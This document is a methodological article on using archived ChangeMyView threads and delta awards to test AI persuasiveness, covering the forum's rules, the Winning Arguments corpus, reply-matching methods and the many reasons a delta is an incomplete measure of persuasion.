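# Archived ChangeMyView threads and delta awards as a measure of AI persuasiveness

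## The forum, the delta and the idea of an archival test

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold and invite others to change their mind. Kal Turnbull founded it in January 2013. A user whose view changes can award a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change, to the reply responsible and explain what changed. The forum had just over 211,000 subscribers when *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) described it, and 4 million members by the time OpenAI (2024) wrote about it in the safety report for its o1 model.

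The result is a large archive of arguments, some with a note in which the reader reports being persuaded. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) knew of no other dataset with such first-hand information when they wrote *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*. Researchers who study AI persuasion can use the archive to run an archival test, in which they have an AI model write a new reply to an old post and compare that reply with the ones people wrote at the time.

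In April 2025 the forum's moderators cited the archival test when they objected to a covert experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments to members. They pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's data "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects", a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators drew the comparison to dispute that the Zurich experiment was necessary or novel. Whether a downloaded copy can stand in for live members depends on what the copy contains, which depends on the forum's rules.

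### What posters and challengers must write

The person who opens a thread is called the original poster, or OP. According to the forum wiki rules that Musi and colleagues copied for their 2018 paper, an OP must personally hold the view, be open to changing it, and explain the reasoning behind it in at least 500 characters. The post's title must sum up the view and begin with "CMV:", and the OP must be free to start answering replies within three hours of posting. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) also lists sincerity, openness and the three-hour window as conditions, so these rules seem to have stayed fairly stable.

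The length rule is useful for an archival test because original posters have to give reasons, so an AI model writing years later can respond to the same stated rationale that the human repliers had. Moderators can count a post's characters, but they largely have to trust that the poster believes what it says.

A challenger is a user who replies to argue against the original poster's view. A reply made directly to the original post is a root reply. The 2018 rules require root replies, but not other replies, to challenge at least one aspect of the stated view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Someone who asks a clarifying question may not be trying to persuade anybody yet, so a root reply without a delta in the archive is not always a failed argument.

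The phrase "however minor" also matters, because a delta need not mean that the poster gave up the main view. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) describes a post whose author held that massive companies and local businesses should not get the same treatment under the law. It drew over a hundred responses in six hours, and the original poster gave deltas to three. One challenger suggested that clear definitions of "large" and "small" would be hard to write, another that the law already treats the two differently, and a third that the fix would probably hurt the people it was meant to help. A challenger could make any of these points while agreeing that big companies deserve stricter treatment in principle.

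The remaining rules cover conduct and require commenters to contribute something meaningful, without being rude or hostile or accusing others of being unwilling to change their view. The wiki text that Tan and colleagues quoted in 2016 gives a link without an argument as an example of low effort, and adds that effort is not judged by length. Moderators enforce the rules by deleting comments. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), they remove replies that are hostile or do not challenge the original post, but do not remove replies for their topic or content if the author has followed the rules. The human replies in archived threads have therefore mostly been screened for manners and relevance but not for quality, and they include plenty of weak arguments.

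### How the rules have moved since 2016

Tan and colleagues warned that the forum did not have all of its rules from the beginning, and some of the wording has changed since they wrote. For example, the 2018 wording puts "CMV" at the start of a post's title, but they print a post about speed limits with "CMV" at the end. Either the rule came later or moderators did not enforce it.

*MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI assistance for moderators, summarizes each comment rule in one line. Its summary says top-level comments must challenge the original poster and doesn't mention clarifying questions, though a one-line paraphrase could easily have dropped them. The delta rule differs more. In the 2018 text, users were asked to award a delta if they had acknowledged or hinted that their view had changed in some way, while the 2025 paraphrase only bans delta abuse or misuse. These may well be two halves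 of one rule, but moderators who pursue withheld deltas would leave a slightly different archive from moderators who remove undeserved ones.

The forum's newest change, its rules against AI-generated comments, affects archival tests most directly. These rules were in place by 2025. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) chose threads written before 2016 for their own archival test, and they emphasize that the dates guarantee that no language model wrote any of the supposedly human replies. Researchers who use newer threads have to trust that members followed the rules, and the Zurich researchers admitted breaking them in a note that Retraction Watch printed.

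### How a delta comes about

To award a delta, a user replies to the comment that changed their view, types the Δ character or the text "!delta", and explains "why and how" the view changed. Tan and colleagues quote that phrase from the forum's wiki. A program called DeltaBot scans the forum for these marks, posts a confirmation in the thread and adds the delta to the commenter's total on a public leaderboard. *Change My Frame* (2024) describes the award as automatic once a user has signalled the wish to make it, so the user alone decides whether their view has changed.

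Users other than the original poster can also award deltas. The Next Web (2019) quotes the forum's page on the delta system as saying that "any user" should award one to a comment that changed their view, and the same was true in 2016. Tan and colleagues nevertheless counted only the deltas that original posters gave in their own threads, which is the natural choice for measuring whether the person who asked for arguments found one convincing. Counting every delta in a thread is a looser measure, because other users may never have held the view as the original poster stated it.

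*Venire* (2024), a paper on a review tool for moderators, reproduces a thread that shows the whole sequence. The original poster claims in the title that Taylor Swift is an average musician. The poster grants that she can hold a tune and play instruments while singing, but ranks her well below Beyoncé as a performer and complains that all her songs are about break-ups. A challenger replies that she has toured for more than a year with sets of three and a half hours, has 11 studio albums, and produced a new double album of 30 tracks in the middle of the tour. The challenger also says that she supports other artists and treats her fans well. The original poster answers that "someone else" had called her average in voice and performance but had said that her personality makes her stand out, and that this was a point worth appreciating. The poster still does not care much for the music, but likes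 that she avoids public drama and helps smaller artists, and ends the message with "!delta".

This award is ordinary but slightly awkward to interpret. The original poster never takes back the claim in the title, which was about musicianship, and gives part of the credit to a different commenter. DeltaBot would still record one delta for one reply.

Identifying the winning comment can also take some care, because an original poster may award the delta several messages after the argument that persuaded them. Dönmez and Falenska therefore treat all the earlier comments by the winning author in that line of the conversation as opinion-changing. By that generous count, 7,254 of the 864,890 comments in the political and social threads they study changed opinions, or a little over 0.8%. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* reports a similar proportion, roughly 1% of 5.8 million replies.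 One post can also produce several winners. In the threads that Tan and colleagues collected, original posters who gave any delta gave 1.5 on average.

### The five parts of an archival test

Archival tests differ a good deal in their details, but each needs the same five things.

1. An old post. It supplies the opinion and the reasons, frozen as the original poster wrote them. One of OpenAI's examples holds that taking one's shoes off should be the default when visiting somebody's house.

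2. Human replies with known outcomes. The archive shows which replies won a delta and which did not. From these the researchers pick a set to compare the AI with, and that set is the human baseline. It may consist of winners only, as in Dönmez and Falenska's head-to-head comparison, or of some wider selection, and a model that looks impressive beside the average reply may look less so beside the winners.

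3. A new AI reply. The researchers show a model the old post and ask it to change the author's mind. Dönmez and Falenska simply add a line to the end of the post telling the model that it has one chance to do so, and take a single answer of at most 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model gets no second message, whereas a human challenger on the forum could come back after an objection.

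4. A substitute judge. Somebody or something has to assess the replies in place of the original poster, who is long gone. This can be a paid rater, a classifier (a program that has learned from past threads to tell winning replies from losing ones) or a language model.

5. A comparison statistic, which turns the judge's verdicts into a number. OpenAI reports a persuasion percentile, the probability that a random AI reply gets a higher persuasiveness rating than a random human reply. If *A* is the rating of the first and *H* the rating of the second, the percentile is 100 × P(*A* > *H*).

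The fourth part leaves the most room for choice, because a judge can answer several different questions. OpenAI's raters grade how persuasive a reply is from 1 to 5. Dönmez and Falenska's crowdworkers say which of two replies would be more likely to change the opinion holder's view, so they imagine another person's reaction rather than report their own. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer still to the forum's own procedure. In one of its set-ups, a language model plays an impartial observer and predicts whether the original poster awarded a delta. The match is still imperfect, because the model's instructions reserve the delta for a total shift or a substantial adjustment of the original stance, while under the forum's 2018 rule a view that had changed "in some way" was enough.

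Researchers can check a judge against the archive before trusting it with AI replies. They show it pairs of human replies, one that won a delta and one that did not, and count how often it picks the winner. This rate is called pairwise accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%. It is easy to confuse with the persuasion percentile, since both are percentages based on comparing replies. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the judge agrees with original posters' decisions, while the percentile measures the AI's persuasiveness using the judge's opinion, with no original posters' decisions to check it against.

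An AI reply written today to an archived post cannot have a delta, because the original poster never saw it. Suppose a model writes a new reply to the Taylor Swift post, perhaps a better one than the challenger's, that looks closely at her songwriting, and a rater prefers it. The rater may have been a fan all along or may never have had an opinion about her. Either way, the rater has no view like the original poster's to change. The original poster also turned out to care about her character, which a rater could hardly have guessed from a post about singing and stagecraft. The original poster gave the archived delta to the human reply, which they read and answered.

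## How the Winning Arguments corpus was built and what it found

Tan and colleagues released the Winning Arguments corpus in 2016 with a study of which replies win deltas. It contains ChangeMyView threads from January 2013 to August 2015. Dönmez and Falenska took their pre-2016 threads from it, and Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) used it in *ARGUS* to study whether stories make arguments more persuasive. The 2016 findings concern only human replies, but they matter for archival tests because they show that many factors besides argument quality are associated with winning a delta.

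Tan and colleagues split the threads by date. They developed their methods on the older threads, the training set, and held back roughly the last four months for testing. Tan wrote in a March 2016 blog post that they collected the held-out threads only after that work. They also allowed themselves only one run on the held-out reply pairs, so they couldn't try many versions of a model and report the one that scored best by chance.

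| | Training set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 January 2013 to 7 May 2015 | 8 May to 1 September 2015 |
| Threads | 18,363 | 2,263 |
| Messages | 1,114,533 | 145,733 |
| Original posters | 12,351 | 1,823 |
| Participants | 69,965 | 16,923 |
| Matched pairs of replies | 3,456 | 807 |

Tan and colleagues count only deltas awarded by the original poster, so they had to leave out threads whose original poster had deleted their Reddit account before the download. Reddit shows all posts from deleted accounts under the name "[deleted]", so nobody can tell whether a later delta came from the original poster.

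The threads are useful mainly because several people try to change the same person's mind about the same issue, responding to the same stated reasons. Researchers can therefore compare replies within a thread without worrying that the winner had an easier topic or a more flexible opponent.

### How Tan and colleagues paired the replies

A challenger often writes more than once. After an opening root reply, the same person may answer the original poster's objections further down the thread. Tan and colleagues treat everything a root challenger writes along one branch of the thread as a single attempt. They then match attempts as follows:

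1. Take an attempt that won a delta.

2. Look at the attempts in the same thread that did not win one, and choose the attempt whose root reply has the most similar vocabulary to the winner's root reply.

3. Remove cases where a root reply has fewer than 50 words. This gets rid of most clarifying questions and other replies that aren't really arguments.

4. Use only threads with at least 10 challengers and at least three failed attempts before the original poster's last reply. Tan and colleagues wanted to be sure that the poster had seen enough counterarguments.

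The measure of similarity in step 2 is Jaccard similarity. Let *A* be the set of different words in one root reply and *B* the set in the other, after removing stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "with"). Then

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the number of words the two replies share, divided by the number of different words in both together. It is 0 for replies with no words in common and 1 for replies with identical vocabularies.

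For a toy example, take the view that visitors should remove their shoes in other people's houses. Suppose the reply "Guests with foot pain should keep their shoes on" won a delta, and two other replies did not:

- "Guests with bad balance should keep their shoes on."
- "Shoes protect feet from cold floors."

Without stopwords, the winner becomes {guests, foot, pain, shoes} and the reply about balance becomes {guests, bad, balance, shoes}. They share two words out of six, so J = 2/6, or about 0.33. The reply about cold floors becomes {shoes, protect, feet, cold, floors}, which shares one word out of eight with the winner, so J = 1/8, or about 0.13. The reply about balance becomes the winner's partner, and the reply about cold floors drops out. (Real replies would need at least 50 words.)

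The matching works as intended here, since both replies in the pair give a medical reason for an exception. But the method is crude because it only counts words. It treats "foot" and "feet" as unrelated, and a reply that made the same medical point in other words could score zero.

One of the real pairs comes from the post about speed limits, whose author thinks people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they aren't reckless. One challenger lists three problems, including who decides what counts as reckless and how courts would determine fault in an accident. The other asks the poster to imagine a road where every driver has chosen a different speed, and argues that limits let drivers know what to expect from each other. The second reply won the delta, which I doubt many readers could have predicted.

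The matching uses only part of the archive. Nabhani and colleagues count 11,643 deltas in the corpus after cleaning it, while the training and held-out sets together contain 4,263 pairs. The 50-word minimum probably removes a fair number of replies, since the median comment in their cleaned version has 59 words, although root replies may well be longer than later comments.

### Timing and persistence

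Tan and colleagues first studied how discussions unfold, leaving the wording aside. They used threads with at least 10 replies from challengers and at least one from the original poster. About 30% of these original posters were persuaded. That rate is much higher than the share of comments that change a view, which Dönmez and Falenska found to be under 1%, because a thread usually has dozens of comments and only one needs to persuade the poster.

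Challengers who arrived early were more likely to win a delta. In threads with at least 10 challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win one as the tenth. Experienced members might see new posts sooner, so Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only first-time participants, and early entry still helped. Perhaps original posters pay closer attention at the start, or perhaps others have already made the best points by the time the tenth challenger arrives.

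This complicates a test that compares old human replies with new AI ones. A reply may have failed partly because it came tenth, and a rater who reads it years later, next to an AI reply, can't tell. The effect is smaller within the matched pairs, where predicting from entry order alone reached only 54.3% accuracy on the training data.

Challengers who came back to answer the original poster were more likely to win a delta than those who wrote once, but long exchanges rarely succeeded. Among challengers who wrote five replies in a back-and-forth with the original poster, about 1 in 3,000 won a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did.

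People tend to keep arguing because the other side hasn't yielded, so long exchanges include many posters who were hard to persuade in the first place. The finding therefore doesn't show that challengers should stop after four replies. The benefit of coming back once or twice is also hard to interpret, because a poster who answers a challenger at all may already be interested in the argument.

Original posters were also more likely to change their view when more people argued with them, though beyond a certain point each additional challenger added less. This could be because more challengers put more pressure on the poster or because they supply a greater variety of arguments. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues looked at single branches of a thread, where people mostly discuss the same argument, and compared branches of the same length, from two to four replies. Branches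 with one challenger changed the poster's view more often than branches with several, so numbers alone don't seem to help. The researchers point out, though, that the root replies that attract several challengers may have been weaker to begin with.

Finally, people who had made more attempts on the forum had higher success rates. Practice doesn't seem to be the reason. Tan and colleagues took challengers who had tried to change at least 16 views, divided each person's attempts into four equal periods, and found no improvement over time. Frequent challengers may have been better from the start, or they may have improved while moving on to harder posts. Either way, the forum's human replies come from people of quite different ability, so how an AI model compares with "humans" depends on whose replies are included.

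### Length and wording

Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression models to predict which attempt in each matched pair won the delta. Logistic regression is a simple method that gives each measured feature of a text a weight and adds up the results. They scored the models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs predicted correctly, which would be 50% for random guessing.

A model that used only word count was right about 60% of the time on root replies and about 66% of the time on full exchanges, which include everything the challenger wrote in that branch. In the speed-limit pair, the winning reply has roughly 190 words and the losing one roughly 110. Longer replies can include more information and more explicit reasoning, but Tan and colleagues warn that making a reply longer doesn't necessarily make it more convincing. The full-exchange figure also partly reflects persistence, because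 a challenger who comes back writes more words.

A substitute judge who picks the winning root reply in 60% of these pairs has done no better than someone who only counts words. If a judge favors long replies, an AI model can raise its score by writing more.

A model that used the vocabulary of the replies, meaning which words they contain and how often, did about as well as the word count. Tan and colleagues got better results by comparing each reply with the original post. If *A* is now the set of words in the reply and *O* the set of words in the post, their four measures are:

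- the number of shared words, |*A* ∩ *O*|
- the fraction of the reply's words that also appear in the post, |*A* ∩ *O*| / |*A*|
- the fraction of the post's words that also appear in the reply, |*A* ∩ *O*| / |*O*|
- the Jaccard similarity of the two, |*A* ∩ *O*| / |*A* ∪ *O*|

They calculated each measure for stopwords, for the remaining content words and for all words together, giving 12 features. With these features alone, the model picked the winner in 65.1% of held-out pairs of root replies. It also beat the word count by about five percentage points on full exchanges.

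The strongest signal was that winning replies used different content words from the original post. This fits the idea that people change their minds when somebody raises a consideration they hadn't thought of, but it doesn't prove it, since a reply can make a familiar point in different words.

### The truncation check

Winning replies tend to be longer, so any feature that grows with length will look persuasive. A long reply has more paragraphs, pronouns and examples than a short one, whether or not they help. Ideally, Tan and colleagues would have matched the pairs for both length and vocabulary, but they didn't have enough data. They chose vocabulary because people in a pilot experiment found pairs with similar vocabulary easier to compare than pairs of equal length.

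To control for length, the researchers cut the longer root reply in each pair to the word count of the shorter one and reran the analysis. In the speed-limit pair, the winning reply would lose roughly its last 80 words, including the example of coming up behind a car doing 40 mph on the highway.

After the replies were truncated to equal length, word count predicted the winner exactly 50% of the time, which is chance. The features that compare the reply with the post still reached about 64%, so their success doesn't depend on length. Features of the reply's own style did much worse than before truncation, but a few still predicted the winner: winning replies contained more links and used calmer words.

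Other results disappeared or reversed when the replies were truncated. Winning replies contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case", but this difference was no longer significant after truncation. In the full root replies, winning replies had a higher Jaccard similarity to the post in stopwords than losing ones, which might suggest that they matched the poster's style, but in the truncated replies their similarity was lower.

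The check is conservative because truncation may sometimes remove the text that persuaded the poster. Tan and colleagues therefore don't treat a feature that fails the check as a false finding. They claim only that a feature that passes must indicate something beyond length.

### Predicting which posters will change their minds

Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its author would award a delta. In a pilot study, people who read two posts picked the persuadable author 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

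Tan and colleagues trained their models on 10,743 posts and tested them on 1,529 held-out posts. Every post had drawn at least 10 challengers and at least one reply from the original poster, so a lack of effort couldn't explain why a poster had kept their view. They also removed posters' later edits and any post containing the word "changed", since posters sometimes add the outcome afterward.

Accuracy would be a misleading score here because, if about 70% of posters keep their view, a program that always predicts "not persuaded" is right about 70% of the time without having learned anything. Tan and colleagues instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen poster who was persuaded than to a randomly chosen poster who wasn't. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

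The AUC on the held-out posts was 0.54. Given one post from each class, the model would rank the two correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler model in Tan's blog post scored 0.531 on the same task.

This small advantage reflected some patterns in how posters wrote. Posters who wrote "I" were more likely to change their view than those who wrote "we", and those who used words like "anyone", "nothing" and "wrong" were less likely to. But these patterns often fail. In Tan's example, a poster argues that people should be able to opt out of taxes if they also give up public services. The poster mostly writes as "I" and ends by cheerfully inviting replies, but no reply persuaded them.

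Some of the difficulty may come from splitting the data by date, because the forum changed over time and the held-out posts are newer. Even so, the low score is discouraging for anyone who wants to judge persuasion in the original poster's place. A rater can read the poster's reasons, but the post gives very little indication of how willing the poster was to give them up.

### What the authors claim

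Tan and colleagues state that they don't claim a causal explanation for any of their observations. Winning replies contain more links, for example, but people who add links may also know the subject better, and adding links to a weak reply might do nothing.

Other researchers have since tried to measure causes. In *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2020) estimated the effect of a debater's reputation on persuasion, using over a million debates from seven years of an online argument platform. They couldn't assign reputations at random, so they used an instrument, which is a source of differences in reputation that should not affect persuasion in any other way. They built it from the competition debaters had previously faced. The 2016 study had no comparable way to isolate the effects of length, links or early entry.

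The other main limit is that the forum's rules favor open-minded posters. Tan and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply elsewhere and whether a change of attitude leads to a change in behavior.

Pairing comments this way has since become common. The *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020), which extends to September 2017, also matches comments that won a delta with comments that didn't. Other work uses the 2016 corpus to test models that predict deltas. *Change My View?* (2026), for example, cuts a conversation off partway through and forecasts whether a delta will follow.

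Tan and colleagues made their pairs to study wording. They wanted two replies that said similar things to the same person, so that differences in presentation would stand out, and they left the study of reasoning strategies to others. Ranking persuaders would require a different sample, because the losing replies were chosen for their similarity to winners and half of all attempts in the pairs won a delta, while almost all comments on the forum fail to. An AI model that beat half of the replies in these pairs would therefore have matched the middle of a group in which half had won a delta, rather than the typical challenger on ChangeMyView.

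## What a delta records and what it leaves out

Studies that use the Winning Arguments corpus label a reply as persuasive if the original poster gave it a delta and as unpersuasive if not. A delta normally appears only if the original poster reads the reply, changes their view at least a little, credits that reply with the change, and takes the trouble to say so. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the reply counts as unpersuasive, and the archive often doesn't show which step was missing.

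### Where a delta can go missing

A busy thread has dozens of comments, and the original poster may not read them all. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers nine years of threads on social and political topics. Original posters gave deltas to 38,165 of the 3,690,687 comments and replied to another 504,550 without giving a delta. The remaining 85% received neither a delta nor a reply.

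These counts show that the original poster engaged with 15% of the comments. Posters may have read some of the other 85% without answering, and many of those comments probably belonged to conversations between other members. About 7% of the comments that the poster answered won a delta, compared with 1% of all comments. As a success rate, 7% is probably too high, since posters are likely to answer the comments that interest them and can't award a delta without answering. The 1% figure is too low because it includes comments that the poster may never have opened.

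A poster may read a reply and find it unconvincing. Most people would assume this when they see a reply without a delta, and it is the only one of the four failures that clearly reflects how persuasive the argument was.

Credit is harder to assign, because a change of mind can have several sources. The poster in the Taylor Swift thread gave the delta to one challenger but credited part of the point to "someone else". Another poster might have given two deltas, or thanked the first person and forgotten the second. A poster might also feel they had worked out the decisive point themselves after reading ten replies that each came close to it.

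A poster who has changed their mind may never announce it. They may have closed the thread, feel embarrassed, or change their view a week later while talking to a friend. *Change My View?* lists this among its limitations, calling the delta a coarse measure that probably underrepresents "partial, private, or delayed shifts". It treats its findings as a conservative estimate of how often persuasion happens.

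A poster could also award a delta out of politeness, or to end a tiring argument, without having changed their view. The forum forbids misuse of deltas, but moderators can only judge what the poster writes.

### Reversals, modifications and concessions

*Change My View?* separates three degrees of change:

- In a full reversal, the original poster explicitly abandons the original view.
- In a modification, the poster revises or qualifies it.
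- In a concession, the poster acknowledges good points without fully changing their mind.

The Taylor Swift delta looks like a concession, since the poster came to appreciate her character but never withdrew the claim about her musicianship. The poster who wanted separate laws for massive companies would have made a modification by limiting the proposal to firms above a certain size. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, because a poster who admits that a rule needs one exception has conceded a point and, strictly speaking, revised the rule.

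The researchers studied 3,051 posts with 293,297 comments from the Winning Arguments corpus. In their data, each comment is labeled as having convinced the original poster, having failed to, or serving only as context. A full reversal and a small concession therefore get the same label, and the paper doesn't report how many comments produced each degree of change. Posters have to explain the deltas they award, so those explanations would be the obvious source for such counts. The researchers suggest that future work look for softening, hedging and partial concessions in the wording of discussions.

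Their forecasting task shows how easily a delta and a change of mind can become confused. They gave Llama 3 models the beginning of a conversation and asked for a rating, from 1 to 10, of whether the original poster would change their opinion. They converted each rating *k* into a probability

*p* = (*k* − 1) / 9

and compared it with whether a delta eventually followed. The models therefore answered a question about opinions, while the scoring depended on deltas. A model that correctly predicted a silent change of mind would have lost points for it.

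Even after the researchers rescaled the ratings using a small amount of data, both models' forecasts were slightly worse than a simple reference forecast. Their skill scores were −0.030 and −0.022, where zero would match the reference. This could be because the models are weak or because the labels record only some changes of view.

A delta doesn't record how much a person's view changed, which could matter a lot when comparing persuaders. If one challenger gets ten people to abandon their views and another gets ten people to admit exceptions, both have ten deltas. Small concessions may also be easier to win than reversals, so a challenger who looks for a weak detail in the post could collect more deltas than one who disputes the main claim.

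### What besides the argument earns a delta

The same researchers also studied which rhetorical strategies tend to win deltas. They had a language model describe the strategies in each reply in a word or two, which produced more than 1,700 different phrases. They grouped these into ten categories with the model's help, and the model then marked which categories each reply used. The researchers used logistic regression to relate the categories to the outcomes.

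In the model that predicted best, conceding and compromising had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Deflecting (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37), and logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16) had negative coefficients. The last result may be weak evidence about good reasoning, because the researchers warn that the label can cover replies that mention evidence without using it well.

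Friendly replies might be better at changing minds, perhaps because people listen more carefully to someone who has granted them a point. They might also make people more willing to acknowledge that their minds have changed. An original poster persuaded by a rude stranger may prefer not to award a delta. Because the delta records persuasion and acknowledgment together, the coefficients can't separate these explanations.

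A challenger's reputation may also influence whether they receive a delta, because their delta total appears next to their username, where the original poster can see it. In *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor and colleagues estimated whether this number itself helps challengers win more deltas. They defined a debate as one challenger's attempt to persuade one poster. In *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, a talk on an early version of the work, Manzoor (2020) reported that 3.5% of these attempts succeeded.

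Comparing challengers with high and low delta totals would be misleading, since people with many deltas may have earned them by arguing well. The researchers therefore used the average position of a challenger's past replies within threads as an instrumental variable. Late replies win fewer deltas, so a challenger who had often replied late should have a lower total than an equally skilled one who had often replied early.

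Those two people could still differ in other ways, so the researchers compared challengers who replied to the same post and accounted for each challenger's past success rate. They also accounted for the position of the current reply, because people may pick threads where they expect to be early. To control for the text of the reply, they used double machine learning. Neural networks predicted each quantity, such as reputation or success, from the text and the post, and the researchers subtracted these predictions and studied only what was left.

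In the version published in 2024, Manzoor and colleagues found that 10 more reputation points increased the probability of success by 31% over the platform average. The estimate in Manzoor's 2020 talk was 26%, or 0.91 percentage points, which would raise the average challenger's chance of success from 3.5% to about 4.4%. Both figures depend on the assumption that, after the controls, past reply position affects current success only through reputation. Challengers who habitually reply early might also do something else that posters like, such as answer their objections quickly, and the data can't fully rule that out.

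An experiment can avoid this problem by changing what posters see. *Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, 2022) reports one run on the forum from December 2020 to March 2021, with the moderators' consent. The researchers hid the delta totals of a randomly chosen half of 19,965 challengers who had at least one delta. The forum's software restored a hidden total whenever the challenger won another delta, so the researchers ran a script every minute to remove it again.

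| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the total on success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.09 percentage points | 0.56 |
| 10–39 | 844 | +1.2 percentage points | 0.010 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 percentage points | 0.043 |
| All | 19,965 | −0.06 percentage points | 0.68 |

Hiding the total made no detectable difference for all challengers taken together. But the average success rate of the most successful challengers fell by 41%, from roughly 5.7% to 3.3%, while that of the middle group rose by 84%, from roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters may see a moderate total as a bad sign and a very high one as a good sign.

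The two significant results call for some caution. The researchers first divided challengers into seven bands, then drew the boundaries of the three larger groups after seeing how the effects varied between bands. This makes it easier to find differences that arose by chance. Only two of the seven bands, 10–19 deltas and 100 or more, showed a significant effect on their own.

The experiment's result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate, which suggests that more reputation helps. The two measure different things, though, because the estimate compares larger totals with smaller ones, while the experiment compares a visible total with none. A very high total seems fairly likely to help, but the evidence for people with lower totals is mixed.

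In an archival test, a rater who sees only the text of an old reply doesn't see the delta total that appeared beside the username for the original reader. If a total of 200 deltas helped the reply win, the rater may find it less persuasive than its delta suggests. Hiding the total doesn't weaken AI replies in this way, because they never had one.

### Position in the discussion network

A challenger's place in the conversation may matter too. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* represents each thread as a network of users, with arrows showing who replied to whom. It compares challengers who won a delta with matched challengers who used similar vocabulary but didn't win one. It measures both challengers' positions in the network immediately before the poster awarded the delta, so that the attention a winner receives afterward doesn't distort the comparison.

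The most informative measure was the number of replies a person had written divided by the number they had received. It averaged 1.66 for winners and 1.51 for losers. A model using only this ratio distinguished winners from losers with an AUC of 0.614, where 0.5 is chance. A model using language features reached 0.648, and one using both reached 0.701.

The network measure adds some information that the wording doesn't contain, but that doesn't mean a good network position persuades anyone. Someone who keeps replying is also more persistent and perhaps more interested in the topic, which would raise the ratio too. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a randomized experiment to establish causes, although they also write that network position "plays a significant role in persuasion success".

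Awarding a delta also changes the thread. After the award, replies to challengers who received one grew by about 2.2 more than replies to their matched counterparts. The figure hardly changed when the researchers excluded replies to the winning argument. People who comment later are therefore joining a discussion in which one challenger has already succeeded and is getting more replies.

### Why a missing delta doesn't prove failure

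Persuasion that posters don't acknowledge looks like failure in the archive. Suppose challengers write 1,000 replies, 60 of them change the original poster's view, and posters acknowledge half of those changes. The archive then contains 30 deltas and 970 apparent failures, 30 of which did change the poster's view.

Whether this error is small or large depends on the question. Only about 3% of the apparent failures are mislabeled, so a researcher who picks one at random will usually pick a real failure. But half of the successes are not recorded, so the measured success rate is 3% when the true rate is 6%.

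More generally, let *s* be the share of replies that shift the poster and *a* the share of those shifts that the poster acknowledges. If every delta is honest, the share of apparent failures that actually succeeded is

*s*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *sa*)

With *s* = 0.06 and *a* = 0.5, this is 0.03 / 0.97, or about 3.1%. The result stays small when persuasion is rare, even if posters often fail to acknowledge it.

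The error may also favor some replies over others. If posters more readily award deltas to polite or famous challengers, the persuasive replies that receive no delta will come disproportionately from blunt or unknown ones. A classifier trained on these labels could then underestimate how often blunt replies persuade, because some of the posters they persuaded never awarded a delta.

Matched pairs have a different problem. Researchers choose the losing reply because its vocabulary resembles the winner's, and similar words often mean a similar argument. In the toy example about taking off shoes, both challengers asked for a medical exception. A poster who had just granted it to the first challenger would have little left to concede to the second.

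The second reply failed because the poster had already changed their view by the time they read it, but it may have been just as good an argument. Early replies have an advantage on the forum generally. This problem is likely to be worse in the pairs than in the general pool of 970, because many replies in the pool are clearly weaker than the winner.

Suppose that in 20 of 100 matched pairs the two replies make the same point equally well, and the delta goes to whichever the poster read first. Someone who judged arguments perfectly would get the other 80 pairs right but could only guess on these 20, so they would score about 90%. If the share of such ties is *r*, the best expected pairwise accuracy from the arguments alone is 1 − *r*/2. The 20% is invented, and the real share could be much lower or higher, but a perfect score isn't a realistic target for a judge who doesn't know which reply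 the poster read first.

Some replies that received no delta from the original poster still persuaded someone else. In the 1,741 threads where the poster changed their view, the preprint of *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* counts 3,098 comments that won a delta from the poster and another 776 that won one from other challengers. Counting only deltas from original posters misclassifies those 776 comments as unpersuasive.

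### Why researchers use deltas anyway

The delta still has advantages over most other measures because it records changes of opinion, which usually leave no public record. Nabhani and colleagues chose the forum because it resembles everyday argument on social media and because its users explicitly mark successful persuasion.

A delta comes from the person the challenger was trying to persuade, and only that person knows whether the reply changed their view. An outside rater can judge only whether it seems convincing. A delta is also tied to a specific reply and comes with an explanation, whereas a survey that found the poster's view had softened after 40 comments would not show which comment was responsible.

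Posters also awarded deltas without a researcher asking them to. Participants in a persuasion experiment may notice what the experimenters hope to find and report a change of mind to be helpful. Posters in the archive were using a forum they had chosen and had no researcher to please, though they had their own reasons to be generous or stingy with deltas.

These advantages make a delta reasonably good evidence that a reply had some effect on the poster, but the absence of a delta is much weaker evidence that the reply had no effect.

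A delta also doesn't record how long the change of view lasts. Posters award it at the time and don't have to report changing back. In slides for a 2021 talk on the reputation study, Manzoor and colleagues draw on psychological theories in which careful attention to content leads to lasting change, while reliance on easy cues such as reputation leads to short-lived change. If those theories apply here, a delta awarded partly because of the delta count beside the commenter's username may reflect a change that soon reverses.

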